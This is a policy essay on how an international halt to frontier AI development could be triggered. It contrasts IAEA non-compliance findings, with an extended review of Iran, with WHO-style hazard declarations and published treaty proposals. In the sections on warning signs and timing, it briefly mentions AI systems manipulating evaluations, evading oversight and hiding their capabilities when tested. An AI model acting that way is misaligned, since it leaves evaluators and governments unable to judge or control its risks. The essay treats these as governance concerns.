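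Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, draws on a history of the negotiations over the standard agreement, which shows that the negotiators thought inspectors were unlikely ever to be able to prove diversion. They wanted the board to be able to act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". But Carlson thinks the board should conclude that diversion has actually occurred only if the evidence makes it more likely than not. He also argues that a state commits a serious breach by refusing to cooperate, whatever happened to the material.

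The board can act on less proof than it would need to establish a breach, but it must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state cannot take the board's finding to arbitration. Paragraph 22 allows arbitration of most disputes about the agreement but expressly excludes findings under paragraph 19.

An early episode suggests that it can be useful for the agency to admit it is uncertain, even without accusing a state of a breach. In 1981 the Director General told the board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Findlay recounts that the Director General took care to say he was not reporting a breach. In Pakistan, the plant had begun to use domestically made fuel that was outside safeguards. Both governments came under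 political pressure and agreed to additional safeguards. Neither had a comprehensive agreement, so the Director General was not using paragraph 19, and both were willing to close the gap in safeguards.

The board has mostly used paragraph 19 alongside an ordinary non-compliance finding. In 1993 it told the Security Council that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify non-diversion, according to the full title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The board made both findings about Iran in 2025. It is therefore hard to know how much an unable-to-verify finding would achieve on its own.

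### The record

The board has made formal findings against six states, including two against Iran.

| State and year | Subject of the finding | Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret weapons programme, discovered after the Gulf War | Passed with more support than any later contested finding | Inspectors dismantled the programme under Security Council orders that predated the finding |
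| Romania, 1992 | A small secret plutonium experiment under the former communist government | No vote | The new government, which had disclosed the experiment, cooperated and the case closed |
| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium accounts that did not match inspectors' measurements, and refusal of access | 28–2–4 | North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons programme that Libya had admitted and given up | No vote | The Security Council welcomed Libya's cooperation; inspections were routine by 2008 |
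| Iran, 2005 | Many years of undeclared nuclear work | 22–1–12 | Report to the Security Council in February 2006; UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | A suspected undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | 17–6–11 | The Security Council took no action |
| Iran, 2025 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites | 19–3–11 | Report to the Security Council in September 2026 |

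The agency's accounting exposed only one of these cases, North Korea, without outside help. Inspectors' measurements there in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Libya and Romania disclosed their own violations. Exiles exposed Iran's secret sites in 2002, Israel bombed the Syrian building before inspectors had heard of it, and Iraq's violations came to light after it lost the Gulf War. This record may understate how well safeguards work, since nobody can count the states that decided against cheating because they expected inspectors to catch them.

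The findings went best where the government had already decided to cooperate, as Libya's had. The board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended it for correcting its non-compliance. Libya soon restored relations with the United States, and by 2008 it had a seat on the Security Council, which Goldschmidt takes as proof that a finding need not lead to punishment. Libya's case does not show that a finding can change the behaviour of an unwilling government, and the record in North Korea and Syria is discouraging.

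Findlay shows that board support for findings of non-compliance fell with each successive contested vote between Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2011, and he treats this as evidence that the process was becoming more political. Support for resolutions on Iran has since risen, from 19 states in June 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 that September. But the board's membership changes every year and these three resolutions did different things, so the figures are only a rough guide to opinion.

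### South Korea and Egypt

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in laboratory experiments. These are the two main ways to obtain material for a weapon. The government insisted that it had neither known of the experiments nor authorized them. In November the IAEA's board called the failure to report them a matter of serious concern, but it passed no resolution and made no finding of non-compliance. Its chairman issued a summary that welcomed South Korea's cooperation and noted that the quantities of material were small.

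The board again settled for a chairman's summary in Egypt's case in 2005. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and some imported fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Its scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories between 1990 and 2003. Egypt blamed unclear reporting requirements.

Goldschmidt thinks South Korea and Egypt were both plainly in non-compliance. He notes that Iran had tested its centrifuges with just 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and the board did not consider that trivial. He suspects that politics decided the South Korean case. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons, so a finding against it would have been embarrassing, and the board had not yet made one against Iran for worse violations. But he accepts that neither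 South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment.

Carlson gives a legal explanation for the same outcomes. In his view, non-compliance means a *material breach*, a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. When a state fails to declare material, the board should start by suspecting diversion, and the state has to dispel the suspicion. Some states can do so by showing that poor training, miscommunication or weak supervision caused the failure. Carlson sees all of these problems in South Korea and Egypt.

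This explanation fits South Korea better than Egypt. By the time of its 2007 report, the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. In Egypt, inspectors were still checking whether the declarations were complete when the board considered the case. Nearly four years later, Goldschmidt complained that the board had received no update. The board may have been right that Egypt had no weapons programme, but it stopped asking before the inspectors could confirm this.

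### Does non-compliance need a definition?

Neither the Statute nor the standard agreement defines non-compliance. Iran has used this to argue that the board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council in 2006, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". Goldschmidt rejects this argument because the Director General had written that Iran was in breach of its obligation to comply, and had used much the same words about Libya, whose guilt nobody disputed.

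Goldschmidt proposes that the board treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General says otherwise, and then adjust the consequences to fit the case, as it did for Libya. He suggests applying this rule retroactively to South Korea and Egypt. He doubts that inspectors would start to hide serious breaches in the agency's confidential annual report to spare states the label, because no inspector would want to have covered up what later proved to be a weapons programme.

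Findlay is sceptical of defining non-compliance. No case so far has followed the path in the Statute, and he expects any definition to fail when the evidence is suspicious but not damning, which is when people need one. He wants the board to keep enough flexibility to try diplomatic solutions. The board also has a reason to be cautious about reporting a case to the Security Council, where one veto can leave the report without any result.

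Findlay's argument for flexibility is convincing about how to respond to a breach. Romania and Libya deserved gentler treatment than North Korea, and no definition could have settled how gentle. The argument is less convincing about how to decide whether a breach occurred, because governments can use that flexibility to protect their friends. The WHO's Ebola committee had a similar difficulty in 2019, when it let the prospect of border closures influence its finding. Goldschmidt's rule would at least require the board to declare the breach before deciding to be lenient.

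The criticism that the board's decisions are political can also be overstated. Iran disputes the findings against it, but the board does not appear ever to have found a compliant state in non-compliance. Its mistakes have probably been failures to make a finding, and delays in making or reporting one.

### Iran, from the 2002 revelations to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors investigated, and in November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work and breached its safeguards agreement.

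The board could have made a finding then, but it held back because Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. Iran signed in December, but the arrangement broke down, and in August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. On September 24, 2005, the board found Iran in non-compliance. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, more than two years after the Director General's critical report.

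The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions in December 2006, but Iran continued enriching. In 2015 it accepted limits on its programme in a deal with six world powers, in return for relief from sanctions. The finding had led to those sanctions, which probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate. But the process took almost ten years, during which Iran built thousands of centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits.

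### The 2025 finding

The second finding came from a separate investigation into traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The investigation dates back to 2018, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). Between 2020 and 2024 the board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. On May 31, 2025, the Director General concluded in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had been part of an organized secret programme until the early 2000s. Because Iran had not given credible answers, the agency could not tell whether the material still existed outside safeguards.

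In its June 12 resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board determined that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. Separately, it found under the Iranian version of paragraph 19 that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It also found that the Director General's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. As in 2005, the board postponed the report to the Council. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, according to Reuters.

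Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% alarmed the board, which noted that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing such material, but none of these findings was based on it. A safeguards agreement does not limit enrichment, so Iran could produce this uranium without breaching it as long as Iran declared the material and let inspectors in. The most dangerous part of the programme was therefore a hazard rather than a violation under the agreement, and the non-compliance finding concerned Iran's refusal to explain much older work.

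On June 13, the day after the vote, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. The finding did not necessarily cause the attack, since an operation of that size would have taken much longer than a day to prepare. But the attack did stop the inspections. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. They have still not seen it.

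Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September 2025 through the "snapback" procedure attached to the 2015 deal, which let them bring back the old Security Council resolutions without risking a veto. They relied on Iran's breaches of the deal. This process was separate from the board's June finding, which the board had not yet reported to the Council. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are back in force, but the board's majority treats them as binding. On that view, all enrichment in Iran is now forbidden, even if Iran conducts it openly.

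### Iran since the strikes

The board took almost 15 months to report the June 2025 finding. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (2026) say it postponed the report at successive meetings to give Iran time to cooperate. They concede that the Statute made the report mandatory, and they argue that waiting achieved nothing. All four governments sponsored the resolutions and had an interest in the outcome, since the United States had bombed Iran and the other three had restored the sanctions. But the dates support their account of the delays.

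More pressure also failed to get inspectors access. In November 2025 the board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections could resume at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, and more nuclear facilities came under attack (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

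On June 10, 2026, the board recalled its finding from a year earlier and regretted that Iran had still not remedied the breach, by a vote of 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions. In that resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the board also restated that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. On September 9 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action, since Russia and China can veto it.

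When the Council met in October, Director General Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The Council does not appear to have taken any new measures afterward. In November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr during the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

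Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool" and suggested that Iran could not admit inspectors in the middle of a war, according to the Associated Press (2026). In November he added that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. He has a point about the loss of access, since inspectors were working in Iran until the bombing. But his objection does not apply to the 2025 finding, which concerns failures to cooperate before the strikes. A state may temporarily restrict access for safety reasons, but Carlson notes that it must then promptly work out with the agency how inspectors can still do their job. Grossi has said that no technical obstacle prevents their return.

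The main question now is whether the agency can account for Iran's enriched uranium. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to up to 60% remains at one site, but it has not been able to verify any of that stock since June 2025. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. The unable-to-verify finding fits this situation better than the original complaint about old traces, and the board could make that finding again without learning where the uranium went.

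## Should an AI halt start from a declared hazard?

Iran could openly enrich uranium to alarming levels without breaking its safeguards agreement, and an AI treaty could easily leave a similar gap. If only a violation can start a halt, the company in the opening example may continue while governments negotiate a new rule. A body with the power to declare a hazard could act sooner.

### The case for a declaration

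Proving fault takes time. The investigation behind the 2025 finding against Iran lasted about seven years, whereas the WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency before anyone had measured the outbreak. Politics explains some of that difference. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a body that had to prove a violation might still be collecting evidence when the model became obsolete.

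A declaration can also cover every developer at once, whereas stopping only the leader would gain little time when its rivals are months behind. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes the same problem between states. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, Washington could lose a strategic advantage, and Beijing has the same worry in reverse. Wagman concludes that restraint is rational for either side only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. A halt for all developers meets this condition better than a finding against one company, as long as each side can check that the other has stopped.

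A hazard declaration is also less embarrassing for a government to accept than a finding of violation, because the government doesn't have to admit that it or its companies cheated. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, recommends the health comparison to the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most.

### What the proposals would have a body determine

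Several published proposals start from a danger rather than a violation, but they would require quite different judgements.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is the closest proposal to a hazard declaration with a duty to halt. Under the treaty, government AI safety institutes examine models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, with some access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty must ensure that its development pauses. The risk could come from misuse, loss of human control or some other malfunction, and nobody has to show that the developer did anything wrong.

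The treaty's drafters would still have to solve two problems. First, a developer has to convince the institutes that a model's risk is acceptable, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the institutes could not decide, which might happen often, the developer would have failed its test but states would not have to pause. Second, the pause applies only to the model under examination. A rival with a slightly weaker model could continue, so the proposal gives up the advantage of stopping everyone together.

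Wagman wants governments to agree on warning signs in advance. Her examples are:

- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does autonomously
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing that suggest aggressive scaling
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

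If the signs showed that developers were approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Someone would therefore have to compare progress in capabilities with progress in safeguards, and there is no agreed way to measure the latter. The last sign on the list is also a developer's own choice, so a treaty could forbid it and treat it as a violation.

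Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, address a narrower question, which is whether an AI incident needs an international response. They assess each incident against eight criteria, which amount to these questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does it belong to an excluded area, such as military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control of it?
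4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should consider them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred. Otherwise the answers determine whether assessors escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it, and none of these outcomes is a halt. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The one loss-of-control case, which involved an autonomous agent, led only to an alert. They discarded a military targeting case at the second question, which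 suggests that a state's military AI project could escape the criteria altogether. The criteria also apply to models already in use. The company in the example learned of its model's ability from an internal test, so there would probably have been no incident to assess.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect little agreement until a crisis forces governments to act. They want states to draft treaties beforehand, with "red lines" that define unacceptable risks. They also want national emergency powers, possibly including temporary restrictions on operating AI systems, that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. One of their precedents is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty. Drafts of the amendment existed for years before states were ready to accept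 it. Under this plan, someone would determine that a crisis of a listed kind had begun, which is probably easier than judging a trend but happens later.

### What the United States and China have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both commitments from the Chinese side.

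The United States and China did not publicly agree on what an incident is. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House fact sheet leaves the term undefined. Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Afterwards, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

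The WHO gives health officials four questions for assessing a report of a strange fever and a 24-hour deadline for reporting. There is no known equivalent of either for officials with access to the AI channel. The eight criteria could serve the same purpose as the four questions if both governments accepted them.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

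Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even a detailed agreement would limit only how armed forces use AI, so developers could keep training more capable models. Neither summit is known to have produced a definition of a dangerous capability or a duty to stop development when a model reaches one.

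### An AI hazard has an owner

A dangerous AI capability belongs to whoever trained the model, unlike the Bundibugyo virus, which nobody made and which has hurt the DRC more than any other country. If an international body declared models that can do most AI research a hazard a week after one company reported having one, everybody would soon know which company and country the body meant. The declaration would work like an accusation, even if it did not formally blame anyone. WHO staff feared in 2014 that governments would take a declaration over Ebola as hostile, even though no government had created that outbreak.

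Wilkinson and colleagues compared the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that a crisis is least likely to produce cooperation if people dispute its origins, if expertise becomes political, or if they can blame specific actors instead of recognising a shared vulnerability. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the finding about blame may matter for AI, because an AI hazard would have an obvious party to blame from the first day.

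Suspicion is already high in China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Washington would probably not welcome a declaration about an American model either, since Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

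One reply is that governments could talk privately first. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that they activate a prearranged technical channel before anyone publicly attributes an incident to a foreign source, so that they could exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. This would give the company's government some time to prepare, but probably not much, because a halt that binds every developer has to be public.

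Wagman's warning signs are a better reply, because governments would agree on them before knowing whose companies would trigger them. A government that has accepted a test can still dispute the measurement, but it will find it harder to call the result an insult.

A general halt also spares the leading company the worst consequence of being singled out, since its rivals must stop too. The rivals may resent the halt more than the leader. If an American company reaches the threshold first, a halt would freeze Chinese companies in second place, and people in Beijing could reasonably call that containment. States that are behind would probably want something in return. Scholefield and colleagues think that trade and a share in AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for joining a treaty.

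### A capability sits inside a company

Outsiders can often detect a disease outbreak even if the government does not report it, but an unreleased AI model gives no comparable signs. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see.

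Gomez and colleagues found that this weakness can make a well-designed trigger fail, because nobody can apply a threshold without the data it requires. A developer may see that its model has helped a user with a weapon but not know what the user does next. The police may later find the weapon without knowing that a model was involved. Models with openly published weights are even harder to monitor, since anyone can modify and run them with limited oversight, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes.

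One remedy is to give outsiders access, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. But the most revealing tests require deep access to a model and security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. China would then have to trust the American institute's findings about American models, and vice versa. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot at present accept third-party access to confidential weights and training processes. Wagman similarly argues that placing outside evaluators inside companies can solve the problem within a laboratory but not between rival states.

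Without needing permission, outsiders can use satellite images and infrared sensing to find data centres, and customs records to see where chips have gone. This evidence is enough to suggest that somebody is training a large model, but it shows little about what the model can do.

Even with full access, a capability is harder to confirm than a disease. A laboratory can confirm a virus from a patient's sample, but no AI test gives so clear an answer, and small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score significantly. Scholefield and colleagues, crediting the researcher Righetti, add that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon.

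Righetti suggests starting with the evidence that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, then designing tests to provide it. A hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. This would be far more convincing than a quiz, but it would be slow, and the tests would have to stop well short of a real weapon.

### A halt has to bind

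The WHO can respond to an emergency despite a good deal of disobedience. Countries that ignored its travel advice over Ebola hurt travellers and the affected economies, but they did not stop the response. A single company could undermine a halt to AI development. If nine companies stop and the tenth continues, the tenth may still build the dangerous model, and it will have gained on the others.

Agreeing that something is harmful does not guarantee joint action either. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated sexual images of people without their consent, and Gomez and colleagues cite a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Just Security argues that the global response failed even though this was an easy case, since child sexual abuse material has no legal protection anywhere.

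A treaty can oblige states to halt once a hazard is declared, but a binding declaration would be harder to make. Fear of border closures was one reason the WHO's Ebola committee held off advising an emergency declaration in 2019. People deciding whether to halt work at the world's AI companies would face far more pressure to wait.

Emergency measures that expire could reduce this pressure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the Director-General of a new international agency change the limits on training immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it by consensus or, if 24 hours of discussion produced none, by majority vote. Companies might tolerate a mistaken halt that lasted only a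 month. A government could still object that its rivals would use the month to cheat.

### A halt should come before the harm

Even the early Ebola declaration of 2026 came after people had died. Such a delay does harm in an epidemic, but health workers can still contain a disease after it has begun to spread. A halt to AI development might accomplish nothing if it came after an AI system had escaped control or helped someone release a pathogen.

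Existing AI laws have much the same weakness. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such rules would usually escalate these incidents only after severe harm had spread, when it may be too late to intervene.

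Gomez and colleagues' third criterion borrows a remedy from the WHO, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They think that acting before harm is justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. The WHO rule is a good precedent for early reporting but a weak one for an early halt, because a reported case does not automatically create an emergency, let alone stop anything.

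Public opinion may be a greater obstacle than the law. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, and they want companies to report incidents partly to build support for a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues base their whole plan on this expectation, though they call the plan second-best. They note that Chernobyl led to international norms on nuclear safety that earlier warnings had not produced.

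A successful early halt would also leave little proof that it had been necessary. If a halt prevents a model from ever running, its developer can keep claiming that the model was harmless, and nobody can safely test that claim by running it. By contrast, when the WHO declares an emergency over a mild disease, people find out that it was mild, as they did with the 2009 influenza pandemic. Because an AI halt is harder to check afterward, the deciding body should publish its reasons in enough detail for other experts to check them, which the WHO's committees have often failed to do.

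### People want the capability

Governments would have strong reasons to dispute a declaration that their own companies' models are hazardous. No health ministry wants an outbreak to continue, but a model that can do most AI research might be worth a fortune to its owner, and it could speed up useful work in medicine as well as the development of its successor. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe both the United States and China as treating AI as essential to global dominance.

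Wagman's answer is to limit an agreement to preventing outcomes that neither side wants. Neither the United States nor China gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or enable a biological attack, and the two countries can agree on this while disagreeing about privacy, censorship and military use.

Declaring a hazard works well for biological weapons, because a company can make its model refuse to help with them and lose few customers. It works less well for automated AI research, because the leading companies are trying to achieve it, even though losing control of it would be bad for everyone. A declaration would have to identify the point at which a valuable ability becomes a hazard, and two reasonable panels of experts could easily disagree by a year about when that point is reached.

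### A training run can be stopped

AI development is easier to stop than a disease in one respect, because it is run by people who can be ordered to stop. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the company's staff can shut it down if the government tells them to. If the company rents its computing, the cloud provider could also cut it off. If states complied, a declaration could stop the hazard from growing within days, which no PHEIC has ever done.

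The advantage shrinks once the model exists. Stopping new training does not remove a model that a company has already built, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Developers can also improve a finished model with much less computing power than they used to train it. A halt order therefore works best while the dangerous model is still in training, which is also when there is the least evidence of danger.

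### Will the evidence be clear in time?

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is based on an objection to any conditional trigger. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. In a note, its drafters advise against letting AI research continue for now while preserving the option to shut it down, as some states might prefer. They give this advice because they think the situation is already out of hand and are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late".

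A conditional trigger needs a period in which the danger is clear enough to declare but people can still control it. There may be no such period. If AI systems speed up AI research, a model's abilities could change a great deal between evaluations. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. The evaluators would then see nothing alarming until it was too late to act.

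One reply is to lower the threshold and act on early signs, as Wagman suggests. This would produce more false alarms, and each would make the next declaration harder to enforce. A lower threshold also brings the two positions closer together. If today's models already cross it, the conditional halt becomes an immediate one, and the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous those models are.

Another reply is to make the developer prove that a model is safe. Unclear evidence would then count against continuing, so nobody would have to wait for the danger to become obvious. Scholefield and colleagues partly do this by requiring developers to convince the institutes, and they report that other researchers would put the whole burden on the developer. This is the strongest reply to the objection, but it makes a conditional treaty nearly as demanding as a ban. If evaluators cannot yet certify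 any advanced model as safe, which is roughly what Britain's institute has said, few frontier models could pass.

Defenders of a conditional treaty can also argue that it is the only kind that could be adopted. A US administration that rejects global governance of AI will not sign a ban in 2026, but it might accept inspections and reporting requirements that would make a later halt possible. The drafters refer readers to colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who are developing proposals for governments that want to take smaller steps.

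Their own treaty also contains a hazard trigger. Developers could still carry out training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and the agency could pause a single run or a whole class of them if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. The drafters therefore accept reliance on declared hazards for models they consider small enough to leave a margin for error. They object to relying on declarations alone for the largest models, where a missed warning might be impossible to correct.

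## Should an AI halt start from a finding against a violator?

If nobody can reliably recognise a dangerous model in time, governments could agree beforehand on what no developer may do, and act against anyone who does it. Inspectors would then have to show that a party broke a rule, which is usually easier than showing how dangerous its model is. The IAEA works roughly this way.

### The case for a finding

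A finding of a violation is based on a promise that a government has already made. Iran disputes the findings against it, but it cannot deny that it signed a safeguards agreement. A government that accepts hazard declarations makes a more open-ended promise, to act on future judgements about AI abilities that nobody has yet described. An administration that rejects global governance of AI might prefer a rule it can read in full before signing.

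A finding also makes clear who has to do what. The violator must, for example, shut down a data centre or let inspectors in, and other governments can see whether it has. Developers who followed the rule keep working. The case closes when the violator has corrected the violation, whereas experts could argue for years about whether an AI capability is still dangerous.

Sanctions are easier to justify after a breach. Under the customary law of state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures against another, such as suspending its own treaty obligations, only if the other has broken an obligation. Governments can apply some pressure without a breach, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports to China. But a finding of a breach lets them do more and gives hesitant governments a reason to join. Britain, France and Germany were able to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2025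 because they could point to Iran's breaches of a deal it had accepted.

Finally, a rule can influence developers before anything dangerous happens. A company that knows what the rule forbids, and expects inspectors to notice a violation, has a reason to comply. A hazard declaration may even give it a reason to hurry, since a halt that binds everyone equally leaves whoever reached the dangerous ability first in the lead. A finding can take that lead away, for example by requiring the violator to delete its model. It is hard to know how much this would deter anyone, just as nobody can count the states that IAEA inspections have deterred.

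### The fullest proposal

The most detailed agreement of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It shares its main compute limits with the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the agreement's working rules apply to computing.

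| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model (*post-training*), above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, but the lower limit on post-training would prevent anyone from improving them much.

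For a run in the monitored range, the government concerned would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing required. Two inspectors physically present at the facility, one for the United States and one for China, would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list.

Governments would also have to find and register their AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to locate these clusters. It would then have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency in charge certified their destruction.

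The figure of 16 chips follows from how long the largest unregistered cluster would take to reach the monitoring and banned levels. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the monitoring level of 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or just over a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

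A violation could consist of exceeding the training limits, starting a monitored run without approval, hiding chips, or doing forbidden research into better training methods. The violator would formally be a state, since each state promises both not to do these things and to prevent them on its territory. A government that discovered an illegal run would have to report and stop it.

Scher and colleagues also propose that unauthorized AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model could do. Carlson would let a state show that carelessness explained its undeclared nuclear material. The AI definition does not allow this defense, although the agency could authorize exceptions in advance for things like medical technology and self-driving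 cars.

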